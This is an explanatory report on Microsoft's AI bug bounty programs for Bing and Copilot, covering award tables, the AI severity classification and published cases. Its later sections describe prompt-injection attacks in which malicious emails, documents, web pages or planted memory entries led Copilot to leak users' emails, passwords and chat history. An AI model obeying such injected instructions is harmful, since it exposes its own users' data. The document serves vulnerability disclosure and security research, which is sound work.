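# Microsoft's AI bug bounty programs for Bing and Copilot

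## What the AI bounties cover and what they pay

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in a product and report them privately. The finder usually also gets public credit, and the company gets time to fix the flaw before criminals use it. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Bounty Programs* listed fifteen bounties, with maximum awards ranging from $15,000 to $250,000. The one for AI, the Copilot Bounty Program, pays up to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

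The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives the reports, rates them and runs the bounties. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, MSRC case managers and engineers first try to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is, which typically takes two weeks. A separate bounty team then decides whether to pay. If several people report the same flaw, the first eligible report wins the award. Researchers must keep the details secret until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and must hold back working attack code for another 30 days. In return, Microsoft promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, since probing someone else's online service can otherwise break computer-crime law. Researchers may ask for one re-review of a decision within 30 days, after which Microsoft's decision is final.

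The Copilot Bounty Program covers only the consumer version of Copilot, a chatbot that anyone can use with a personal account on the web, on a phone or in the Edge browser. It does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate workplace assistant for people who sign in with a work or school account. The workplace assistant can read the user's mail, files and chats, so an attacker who manipulates it may reach an employer's documents.

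How much a flaw earns depends partly on its severity level. Microsoft uses four:

- Critical: an attacker could do grave harm, often without any action by the victim.
- Important: an attacker could still expose or alter people's data, but usually needs the victim to do something first.
- Moderate: the harm is limited, or the attack works only under restrictive conditions.
- Low: the harm is slight, and the finder earns no award.

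### From Bing to Copilot

Microsoft added the chatbot Bing Chat to its search engine in February 2023. That April, before its AI bounty program existed, it added bing.com to its bounty for online services, which gave Bing Chat limited coverage. The eligible flaws listed by WinBuzzer (2023) were common in web security, such as cross-site scripting (planting a script that runs in another visitor's browser) and bypassing a login, and none involved the language model itself.

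Microsoft opened its AI bounty to everyone on 12 October 2023, crediting an earlier AI security research challenge for invited researchers and an update to its table for rating AI flaws. The program first covered Bing's AI features: Bing Chat, its enterprise version and Bing Image Creator in the browser, and the Bing integrations in Edge, the Microsoft Start app and Skype's mobile app. It sought flaws of Critical or Important severity. Awards ran from $2,000 to $15,000, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Debuts AI Bug-Bounty Program, Offers $15K* (2023). Bathgate notes in *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* that OpenAI's bounty offered up to $20,000 at the time.

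The program's scope changed as Microsoft rebranded its AI products. On 11 April 2024 the program moved from Bing to Microsoft Copilot, and in October 2024 Microsoft redefined the scope as "Copilot AI experiences" and Bing's generative search. Microsoft removed Bing from the scope in March 2025 because the address for generative search by then redirected users to Copilot.

The largest rise in awards came on 19 November 2024. Microsoft announced that it was "permanently doubling all Copilot bounty awards" at the start of Zero Day Quest, its hacking contest. A month later the range stood at $4,000 to $30,000. The award table at that point held only three types of flaw, all specific to AI, and Microsoft paid the same for each:

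- Inference manipulation changes a model's response without changing the model. It includes prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys text from an untrusted source, such as an instruction hidden in a web page.
- Model manipulation tampers with the model itself.
- Inferential information disclosure extracts training data, model weights or other users' inputs by querying the model.

A Critical flaw of any of these types could earn $30,000, and an Important one $12,000.

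The program took its present form in early 2025. In January Microsoft added new types of flaw to the award table. On 6 February it added Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram, began paying for Moderate flaws and gave the program its current name. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* capped awards for Moderate flaws at $5,000 and added a second severity scale, the one Microsoft already used for ordinary online services. The program had begun by paying for attacks on AI models, but by then it paid for nearly any serious flaw in the service around them. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Bug Bounty Program, Increases Payouts* listed paid types ranging from inference manipulation to code injection and login flaws.

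Microsoft removed model manipulation from the bounty table in September 2025, when it aligned the program with its revised AI severity classification. The other revisions since then have mostly followed changes to the product. Microsoft removed Copilot Pro from the scope when it stopped selling it, and added Copilot Mode in Edge.

### The present scope and awards

As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers Copilot at copilot.microsoft.com and copilot.ai, in Edge on Windows, in the Copilot apps for iOS, Android and Windows, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Researchers must test with a personal account. They may create several accounts of their own to show that one account can access another's data, but they may not access real users' data.

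Awards now range from $100 to $30,000, depending on the type of flaw, its severity, and whether the report is complete. Each cell of the table below lists the award for a Complete report first, then the award for one that is not complete, which is a tenth as much. The first figures are the amounts Microsoft listed for the best reports in May 2026, and they are consistent with both ends of the current range.

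| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection; deserialization of untrusted data | $30,000 / $3,000 | $20,000 / $2,000 | $5,000 / $500 |
| Login flaws; SQL and command injection; server-side request forgery; improper access control | $20,000 / $2,000 | $10,000 / $1,000 | $3,000 / $300 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 / $1,200 | $6,000 / $600 | $2,000 / $200 |
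| Inference manipulation; inferential information disclosure; cross-site scripting | $8,000 / $800 | $4,000 / $400 | $1,000 / $100 |

The flaws in the top row can let an attacker run their own code on a system. Code injection does this directly. Deserialization flaws arise when a program rebuilds stored objects from data an attacker has crafted. Server-side request forgery, in the second row, lets an attacker make a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly.

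The two types specific to AI are in the bottom row. A Critical inference manipulation earns $8,000, a little over a quarter of what a Critical code injection earns now and of what the same flaw earned in December 2024. Microsoft called its doubling of awards permanent, but it has not lasted for these flaws. The doubling raised the top award from $15,000 to $30,000, so $8,000 is about half the top award before the doubling. The maximum is still $30,000, so it does not reflect the cut. Microsoft probably made the cut on 16 May 2025, when it updated the award table without noting what had changed.

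Microsoft may think that prompt injection does less damage than running code on Copilot's servers. An attacker who runs code there might reach every customer, whereas an injected instruction usually works on one user's conversation at a time. But *Microsoft、Dynamics 365・Power Platformのバグ報奨金を最大6万ドルへ クロステナント脆弱性を重点評価* (三村, 2026) reports that the bounty for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, Microsoft's business applications and its tools for building them, pays up to $30,000 for inference manipulation. That is nearly four times what Microsoft can pay for the same type of attack on Copilot. Business applications hold company records, which may explain the gap. TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues* reported that the program already paid for AI flaws in 2025, though only for Critical and Important ones.

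The award therefore depends a good deal on the type that Microsoft assigns to a report. Suppose a hidden instruction makes Copilot send a stranger's chat history to an attacker. The technique is inference manipulation, worth at most $8,000, but the result looks like information disclosure, worth up to $12,000. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays the highest. Researchers thus have good reason to document an attack's result as carefully as its technique, although Microsoft chooses the type.

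### What makes a report Complete

Until October 2026 MSRC graded the quality of each report as high, medium or low. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* keeps those definitions for reports that arrived before 8 a.m. Pacific time on 20 October 2026. Any later report is either Complete or Not Complete. Microsoft (2026) requires a Complete report to contain at least:

- clear steps to reproduce the flaw
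- a reliable proof of concept, cut down to the minimum
- the type of flaw
- an accurate technical analysis, with the root cause as far as the researcher can find it
- the affected platform and version, and the affected component where there is one
- the conditions the attack needs, including who the attacker is and what must already be in place
- the impact, meaning what the attacker could achieve and what it would affect
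- any further evidence that Microsoft asks for with that type of flaw

A report missing even one item is graded Not Complete. The grade is separate from severity, and a Complete report can still earn nothing if the flaw is too minor or out of scope.

For Copilot, Microsoft has also asked researchers to include the conversation ID, which they get by typing "/id" into the chat, so that engineers can find the exact exchange. The requirement for a reliable proof of concept may be harder to meet for AI flaws than for others, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An injection that works today may fail when an engineer tries it.

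Microsoft says the rule lets its staff assess flaws sooner, because they spend less time asking for more evidence. The company also wants researchers to know in advance what it expects and how completeness will affect their award. The code of conduct in the general guidelines has a separate rule about AI-written material. It makes researchers responsible for the accuracy of anything they submit, including text that AI tools produced, and allows Microsoft to suspend people who send many reports that no human has checked.

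The change reduces awards for low-quality reports. In May 2026, a low-quality report of a Critical code injection still earned $10,000, a third of the full award. It would now earn $3,000. For a Critical inference manipulation, the award for a low-quality report fell from $2,000 to $800. A medium-quality report of that flaw used to earn $5,000, and now earns $8,000 if it is complete or $800 if anything is missing.

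Deciding when to report a flaw has also become harder. MSRC bases the grade on the first submission and pays only the first person to report a flaw. Reporting at once may reduce the award to a tenth, but a researcher who waits to finish the analysis may lose all of it to someone else. Under the guidelines, a researcher who sends a working exploit within 90 days of the original report may receive an additional payment, at Microsoft's discretion.

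### What Microsoft does not pay for

The Copilot program has several AI-specific exclusions, which together rule out much of what the public considers "hacking" a chatbot.

- Prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Someone who talks Copilot into ignoring its instructions in their own chat has harmed no other user. The injection has to have a security impact on somebody else.
- Leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. In 2024 Microsoft mentioned these only as a kind of hallucination, in which the model "supposedly" revealed its prompt. The later wording excludes any attack that aims to leak the prompt, in whole or in part.
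- Flaws in OpenAI's models. Researchers must report these to OpenAI, even if they found them through Copilot.
- Content-related issues, meaning harmful, false or offensive output. Researchers can send these to MSRC through the same portal under the heading "AI derived harm", but they earn no bounty.
- Hallucinated code execution, where the model pretends to run code that a user has given it. The output can look like a serious breach even though no code has run.

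Two general exclusions can also affect prompt injection reports. Microsoft may refuse to pay for a type of flaw when it is already investigating a broad fix for that type. Prompt injection is a likely candidate because many separate attacks exploit the model's inability to reliably distinguish data from commands. Microsoft may also reject flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". Both exclusions leave room for judgement, and researchers cannot know beforehand which fixes Microsoft is working on.

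A report that falls outside the Copilot program may still earn a smaller sum under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, which is particularly important for the workplace assistant.

### The short-lived bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot has had its own bounty for one month, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Microsoft opened it only to participants in that year's Zero Day Quest, a live hacking event limited to 45 invited researchers. They qualified through earlier bounty awards or an open contest from 4 August to 4 October 2025.

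The scope included the assistant on the web, in Edge, on phones and in Windows, as well as inside Excel, OneDrive, Outlook, PowerPoint, SharePoint, Teams and Word. Only flaws rated Critical or Important earned money. The awards largely matched those for the consumer Copilot, with $30,000 for a Critical code injection and $8,000 for a Critical inference manipulation, but information disclosure earned at most $8,000, against $12,000 in the consumer program. The lower award is strange because the workplace assistant can read company mail and the consumer one normally cannot.

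The workplace assistant had no dedicated bounty before 17 February 2026, the launch date in Microsoft's revision history. At its live event in March and April 2025, Microsoft offered temporary bonuses under the consumer program and a special Copilot challenge that required a personal account. Some flaws in the workplace assistant may have earned money through the bounty for Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook and Teams, because in December 2024 Microsoft was sending reports on "Copilot related online services" to that program.

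No standing program for Microsoft 365 Copilot has followed. Microsoft's list of bounties in July 2026 included the consumer Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. In November 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program* covered the online versions of Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and other services, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works across them. Its award table listed no AI vulnerability types.

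The remaining source of awards is the Standard Award Policy, which applies to Microsoft's own domains and cloud services where no specialised program pays more. It pays $5,000 for a Critical flaw and $2,500 for an Important one, or a tenth of that for an incomplete report. It fits the wider policy Microsoft announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), which makes a Critical flaw in any of its online services eligible for an award. The Standard Award Policy does not mention Microsoft 365 Copilot by name, but it very probably applies, because the assistant is a cloud service on a Microsoft domain and the policy refers to the AI severity classification.

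A Critical prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot can probably earn at most $5,000, which is $3,000 less than the same type of flaw can earn in the consumer chatbot. A researcher might earn more by showing that an attack through Microsoft 365 Copilot exposes data in Outlook or Teams. If Microsoft accepted this as a Critical information disclosure flaw in one of those services, it could pay $12,000.

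## How Microsoft rates the severity of an AI flaw

Microsoft rates the severity of an AI flaw using a published table called the AI severity classification, also known as its AI bug bar. In *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Microsoft research manager Andrew Paverd said that any bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug. Researchers and engineers also need common terms for what a flaw affects and how severe it is.

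The classification is a guideline. Microsoft also weighs how easy a flaw is to exploit, and reserves the right to rate anything the table does not cover as it sees fit. The table covers only attacks that work through the model itself. For example, if someone copies a model's weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft treats that as ordinary information disclosure.

### Attacks that change a model's response

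Inference manipulation includes two kinds of attack. One is prompt injection. The other is input perturbation, in which an attacker makes small changes to a valid input so that the model gets it wrong, for example altering a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it. Microsoft rates both by what the attacker can achieve:

- Critical: the attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, and the attack is zero-click, meaning that the victim does not have to do anything.
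- Important: the attacker can do the same things, but only if the victim takes some action, such as clicking a link.
- No security rating: the attacker can only influence what the model writes. Microsoft calls this a content-related issue.

The last rule excludes some attacks that hurt other people. For example, an attacker could hide text on a web page that makes Copilot recommend a fraudulent shop to anyone who asks about shoes. The victims may lose money, but the attacker has not taken data from Copilot or acted through anyone's account. Under a literal reading of the table, this is a content-related issue.

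The line between Critical and Important is also not entirely clear, because Microsoft's examples of user interaction include only clicks. They don't cover a user who asks an assistant an ordinary question and so causes it to read a malicious document. Whether asking the question counts as interaction can determine the rating and half the award.

The table has no Moderate level for these attacks, although the Copilot bounty pays $1,000 for a Moderate inference manipulation. Microsoft probably uses the Moderate rating when an attack would otherwise be Important but is hard to carry out.

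### Attacks that extract information

For inferential information disclosure, the rating depends mainly on how sensitive the information is. Microsoft sorts data into four classes in its severity classification for online services:

- Highly Confidential: data whose exposure would do significant harm to the business, its partners or its customers, such as payment data and customer data.
- Confidential: data whose exposure would do moderate harm, such as confidential source code.
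- General: business data that is not meant for the public.
- Public: data meant for anyone, such as open source code.

The table below shows how these classes affected each attack's rating in the November 2024 version of the AI severity classification. For model theft, which Microsoft calls "model stealing", the class applies to the model's design and weights.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
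|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | The missing part of a training record that the attacker partly knows | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | A sufficiently accurate copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records from one group | Moderate | Low | Low |
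| Model theft | The model's design or weights, or enough to build a working equivalent | Critical | Important | Low |
| Input extraction | What another user typed into the model | Important | Low | Low |

Membership inference can reveal private information. If a clinic trained a model on its patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person was a patient there.

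All these attacks have to give the attacker enough confidence in the result. A model that produces a plausible home address may have memorised it or made it up, and a researcher has to show which. Microsoft does not publish a threshold for this confidence.

Model theft is the only attack in the table that can be rated Critical. The $8,000 that the Copilot bounty lists for a Critical inferential disclosure is therefore hard to earn, especially since Microsoft refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Microsoft rates stealing a confidential model as more severe than reconstructing a customer's confidential records from it. It may reason that a stolen model is a complete loss, while reconstruction usually recovers a few records at a time.

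Severity also depends on how the data is exposed. In the online services table, Microsoft gives missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data as an example of a Critical flaw. If an attacker gets the model to reveal another user's equally sensitive input, the flaw is only Important. When Microsoft added the online services table to the Copilot program in February 2025, it said it wanted to assess Copilot flaws as rigorously as flaws in its other online services. It did not explain how to choose between the tables when a flaw fits both.

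### A worked example

In the earlier example, a hidden instruction makes the consumer Copilot send another user's chat history to an attacker. If the attack is zero-click and the report is Complete, the flaw is Critical as inference manipulation, which earns $8,000. It may also qualify as Critical information disclosure, which earns $12,000. Microsoft pays only the higher award, so the researcher should get $12,000 if the company accepts both types.

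Neither severity table has a row for information disclosure, so its rating requires some interpretation. But customer data is Highly Confidential, and nearly every flaw in the online services table that exposes such data is Critical.

Changing one fact at a time gives different results:

- The victim must click a link. The inference manipulation becomes Important and earns $4,000. Information disclosure earns $6,000 if Microsoft lowers that rating too. It might not, because the online services table ties severity mainly to the data, and the data has not changed.
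- The injection changes only Copilot's answer, and no data leaves. This is a content-related issue and earns nothing.
- The report is not complete. The flaw is still Critical, but the award falls to $800 as inference manipulation or $1,200 as information disclosure.

Microsoft decides the type, which is worth $4,000 in the original case. It also judges how easy the attack is to carry out. An injection that works once in fifty attempts might rate lower than one that works every time, but neither table shows by how much.

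### How the classification has changed

Microsoft had a list of attacks on AI systems more than three years before it launched Bing Chat. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote it as a supplement to the company's bug bar, for staff who triage security reports. It covered only deliberate attacks, including data poisoning, model theft and membership inference. One example was a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because an attacker shone coloured light on the sign. The list described threats and their business risks but did not assign severity levels. It now refers readers to the MSRC classification.

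Microsoft announced that classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* on 8 August 2023, two months before the AI bounty opened. The table below compares it with two later versions.

| Subject | August 2023 | November 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for injected instructions | Command injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Output changed for another user, with no data stolen | Higher severity | Content-related issue | No severity given |
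| Model manipulation | Included | Included | Removed |
| Extracting the system prompt | Rated by the prompt's sensitivity | Not in scope | Not a vulnerability |
| List of content categories | None | None | Eleven categories, in or out of scope |

In 2023 Microsoft used the term "command injection" because, it argued, getting text into a prompt was a flaw only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour. Making the model perform a completely different task counted, but adding irrelevant information did not. The term also covered commands hidden in images. The 2024 version switched to "prompt injection", the name most researchers use, without giving a reason. Its definition addressed the earlier concern by requiring a specific security impact.

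Microsoft changed the rating rule as well as the name. In 2023, severity depended on who saw or relied on the manipulated response. Microsoft excluded attacks that affected only the attacker and gave higher severity to those whose output reached other users or influenced decisions about those users. The fraudulent shop would probably have qualified. By November 2024, the attacker had to steal data or perform a privileged action for an attack to qualify. The only explanation Microsoft gave in that version was that it assesses content separately, under its principles for responsible AI.

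Model manipulation meant tampering with a model during training, for example by adding poisoned records that give it a backdoor. In 2024 Microsoft rated this Critical if the model's output reached or affected other users, and Low if it affected only the attacker. Microsoft removed the category from the bounty table in September 2025, explaining in its revision history only that the change matched the classification. Microsoft may have found the category of little use to outsiders, who cannot retrain Copilot to prove that a backdoor survives. Someone who gained access to the training data would probably also have found a conventional flaw, such as improper access control, for which Microsoft still pays.

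By November 2024, Microsoft no longer gave system prompts a severity rating, and that version of its ratings gave no reason. Its 2023 announcement had said that "not in scope" usually meant the impact was limited to the attacker. That fits a prompt containing only instructions for tone and behaviour, but not one in which a developer has left a password. By June 2026, Microsoft no longer considered extracting a system prompt a vulnerability.

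Microsoft does not appear to be planning another general revision. Microsoft (2026) told customers in May that the pace of vulnerability discovery was rising, but that it was not changing its bug bar or its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix. It did not rule out changing either later.

### How Microsoft compares with other AI vendors

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They took the vendors from nine product lists by the market research firm Gartner, searched for each company's reporting policy and found 168 documents. For the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, they traced changes over time. They compared the policies with 260 academic papers and 320 incidents involving these vendors. The latest version dates from January 2026.

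They sorted the vendors into three groups:

- Proactive (46 vendors): the company says how to report AI flaws, and usually which ones count.
- Silent (115 vendors): the company accepts reports, but its policy does not address AI flaws.
- Restrictive (103 vendors): the company refuses AI reports or has no reporting channel.

Of the 103 vendors in the "restrictive" group, only seven explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, although the label suggests a deliberate policy.

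Microsoft is in the proactive group and is one of nine vendors, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, that Piao and colleagues call "active supporters". They say Microsoft is one of only four of the nine that have a separate severity table for AI. Microsoft also made the most AI-specific policy changes of any vendor, mainly to its rewards. In 2023, Microsoft and Google became the first to state that model theft was in scope, seven years after researchers published the first such attack. The study measured the clarity of Microsoft's rules and did not examine how any vendor handles the reports it receives.

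Only 33 bounty programs published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for conventional flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaw. Microsoft's current awards are nearer the low end of this range. Of the twelve conventional flaw types in the Copilot award table, seven earn more than the two AI types and five earn the same.

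Excluding harmful content is common. Among policies that mentioned harmful or insecure output, ten accepted it and twelve did not. Three policies accepted jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and eight did not. Ten accepted prompt injection and four did not, so Microsoft, which pays for it, is in the majority.

### Why Microsoft treats harmful content separately

Piao and colleagues argue that vendors concentrate on technical flaws, while most public AI incidents concern content safety. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents they studied, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of these problems as vulnerabilities. They name Microsoft among the companies that give significant attention to model theft and adversarial examples (the attacks Microsoft calls input perturbation), although these accounted for under 10% of incidents.

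"Most" is an overstatement, since 41% is the largest share but not a majority. The incidents also come from a public database that depends heavily on press reports and public submissions. An offensive chatbot answer makes a good news story, while a company may fix a data leak quietly or never notice it. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their figures strongly suggest that content problems are common, but give little reason for a security bounty to pay for them.

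Microsoft separates security flaws from safety problems mainly because they call for different standards. A security team can check whether data reached someone who should not have it, but deciding whether an answer is hateful or misleading requires a content policy. The company's AI Red Team, an internal group that attacks Microsoft's own AI systems, makes the same distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It classes data theft and prompt injection as security issues, and hate speech, violence and self-harm as safety issues. The team defines the safety categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

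In 2024 Paverd said Microsoft was concentrating on security issues "at the moment" and planned to think more broadly later. The eleven content categories in the June 2026 classification are a step in that direction, because they show researchers which kinds of content Microsoft wants reported. However, the Copilot bounty excludes all content-related issues, so it pays nothing for these reports even when they are "in scope". The categories also have no severity levels, so researchers cannot tell which problems Microsoft considers most urgent.

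Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated reporting channels, monitoring of trends and sharing of data with outside researchers, but they do not ask vendors to pay for reports of harmful content. Microsoft partly meets these recommendations by accepting reports of "AI derived harm" through its portal.

The separation is easier to defend when a user provokes a bad answer in their own chat than when an attacker plants one in another user's chat. In the same interview, Paverd said that researchers must report a prompt injection that can harm other users "in some way". The fraudulent shop meets that test, but it would probably earn no bounty under the current rules.

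Content reports may not earn public credit either. Microsoft used to thank people on an AI safety page, where its *Acknowledgements* listed only David Noever of the company PeopleTec in November 2025. In July 2026 Microsoft replaced that page with Special Mentions, a list for researchers who submit valid security or AI safety reports, whether or not the reports earn a bounty. To qualify, a researcher needs at least one report rated between Low and Critical. Content-related issues have no severity rating, so a researcher who reports only harmful content appears to be ineligible, unless Microsoft rates such reports privately or makes an exception.

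## How Microsoft has handled reported Copilot flaws

Security researchers often publish their findings after Microsoft fixes a flaw, so outsiders can compare the company's rules with its decisions. In the six main cases below, all of which Microsoft fixed, the attacker used prompt injection to steal a user's data. One of the researchers, Johann Rehberger, reported receiving a bounty, while another, Adam Logue, received none for a similar flaw in the same product.

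### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

The security firm Varonis found both of these attacks, and each required the victim to click a link. SearchLeak affected the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant. Toulas (2026) reported in *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool* that an attacker could steal emails, calendar entries and documents. The stolen emails might contain passwords or access codes. Microsoft fixed the flaw in early June 2026.

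Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical, although its AI severity classification rates a prompt injection that needs a click as only Important. But SearchLeak also relied on two conventional weaknesses, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* identified as a timing flaw in the code that cleans up web content and a server-side request forgery in Bing. Microsoft may therefore have used its severity table for online services, where the rating depends mainly on how sensitive the exposed data is.

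The flaw scored lower on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale from 0 to 10. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft gave it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. They may have disagreed about whether to count the victim's click. In CVSS version 3.1, an attack over the internet that exposes data but changes nothing can score 7.5 if the victim does nothing, and 6.5 if the victim has to act.

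Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer Copilot in which one click made it carry out an attacker's instructions with access to the victim's chat history, saved memories and connected apps, such as Gmail and Google Drive. In one test, Varonis extracted a password from an email. The firm also showed that a malicious web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions stayed there until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password.

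Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives CoSnitch's CVSS score as 8.8.

CoSnitch appears to qualify for the Copilot bounty, since it affected a product the program covers and harmed someone other than the attacker. At the amounts Microsoft listed in May 2026, a top-quality report would probably have earned $4,000 to $12,000, depending on the type and severity Microsoft assigned. Varonis thanked Microsoft for working with it on the fix but did not say whether it received a bounty.

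### ReLeak and EchoLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak*, by Simonovich (2026) of the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each attack began with a malicious email that the victim did not have to open. The email took effect when the victim made an ordinary request and Copilot retrieved the message to help answer it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

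One of the three attacks took data out of the company through images, another through files that Copilot created, and the third through the tool Copilot uses to run code. According to Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026), Cato reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code tool flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November.

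Microsoft gave the code tool flaw its highest rating, Critical, even though the victim had to ask Copilot something. This may mean that asking the assistant an ordinary question doesn't count as user interaction, a point the AI severity classification leaves open. But Microsoft may instead have chosen the rating because the attack also broke through the tool's network restrictions.

Members of the same team had found EchoLeak, an earlier zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, while working at Aim Security, which Cato later acquired. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that a single email could extract any data in the assistant's working context. The researchers called it the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by 11 June, when Willison (2025) wrote about it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click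 AI Vulnerability*.

A year later, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made," as quoted by Faisal. Microsoft had given Copilot new abilities, several of which created new ways for data to leak. Its filters against injected instructions did not stop any of the three ReLeak attacks. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from a gloomy assessment. But the cases show that Copilot was still open to attacks of the same general kind after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

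### A bounty paid and a bounty refused

Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his security blog Embrace The Red, describes how a malicious document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the user's emails. He demonstrated the attack in Word and Excel. The victim only had to use Copilot normally. He later showed a persistent version, in which instructions planted in Copilot's memory made it leak passwords from future conversations.

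His timeline for the main flaw is unusually complete:

- 16 October 2025: he reported it.
- 12 November: MSRC confirmed that it could reproduce the flaw.
- 19 November: he sent a full demonstration of the lasting version.
- 17 December: Microsoft awarded a bounty. He did not give the amount.
- 5 March 2026: Microsoft marked the flaw as fixed.

Microsoft therefore paid him 11 weeks before it finished the fix. Researchers do not necessarily have to wait for a fix before Microsoft pays them.

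The flaw Logue reported involved Mermaid, a tool that turns text into diagrams. A malicious Excel document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot collect the user's recent emails and leak them if the user clicked a fake login button. Logue discussed the flaw with MSRC staff at the DEF CON hacking conference and sent a full report on 15 August 2025, according to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. MSRC had trouble reproducing it, but confirmed it on 8 September after he sent video evidence. Microsoft fixed it on 26 September by removing interactive links from the diagrams.

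Microsoft accepted that the flaw was real and worth fixing, but denied Logue a bounty only because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the scope of the program. A summary of his own post on daily.dev gives the same reason.

Rehberger reported his flaw two months after Logue, when the workplace assistant still had no bounty of its own. Microsoft may have paid him under a policy, announced in 2025, that a Critical flaw in any of its online services could earn an award. His attack needed no click, so it had a better chance of a Critical rating than Logue's. Microsoft may instead have paid through its Microsoft 365 bounty, because the attack worked inside Word and Excel. Either way, a researcher with a flaw in the workplace assistant could not easily have predicted the outcome.

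MSRC took 24 days to confirm Logue's flaw and 27 days to confirm Rehberger's, compared with the two weeks it describes as typical. Both men sent important evidence after their first submission. Under the newer rule on Complete reports, MSRC might grade similar reports as Not Complete, which could reduce researchers' awards, although it could still choose to pay extra for a later demonstration like Rehberger's.

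### Speed and severity compared

The table below lists each flaw's CVE (its public identifier) where one is known. The times for ReLeak are approximate because Cato sent its three reports over several weeks.

| Flaw | Product | CVE | Severity | Time from report to fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2025-32711 | Critical | 4–5 months | Unknown |
| Logue's Mermaid flaw | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unknown | Unknown | 6 weeks | Refused |
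| Rehberger's main flaw | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-24299 | Unknown | Nearly 5 months | Paid |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-42824 | Critical; CVSS 6.5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | CVE-2026-24301 | CVSS 8.8 | About 8 months | Unknown |
| ReLeak: code tool | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-78501 | Critical; CVSS 8.6 | 4–7 weeks | Unknown |
| ReLeak: created files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-124132 | Unknown | About 3 months | Unknown |
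| ReLeak: images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2026-124115 | Unknown | About 3 months | Unknown |

How quickly Microsoft fixed a flaw probably depended more on the difficulty of the repair than on the flaw's severity. CoSnitch, which involved three separate weaknesses, has the highest CVSS score in the table but took the longest to fix. In contrast, Microsoft could deal with Logue's flaw by removing a feature that few people would miss.

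Most of these accounts come from the people who found the flaws. Varonis and Cato sell security products, and alarming attacks with memorable names help advertise them. Their claims about what an attacker could steal are still credible because Microsoft assigned identifiers to the flaws and fixed them, but their accounts of how Microsoft behaved are harder to check.

The sample is also skewed towards successful reports, because a firm has little reason to publicise a finding that MSRC dismissed, and a researcher may not bother to write one up. Refusals are therefore probably much more common than these cases suggest. In the many cases where the bounty is unknown, Microsoft may or may not have paid, since it also fixes flaws without paying for them, as it did with Logue's.

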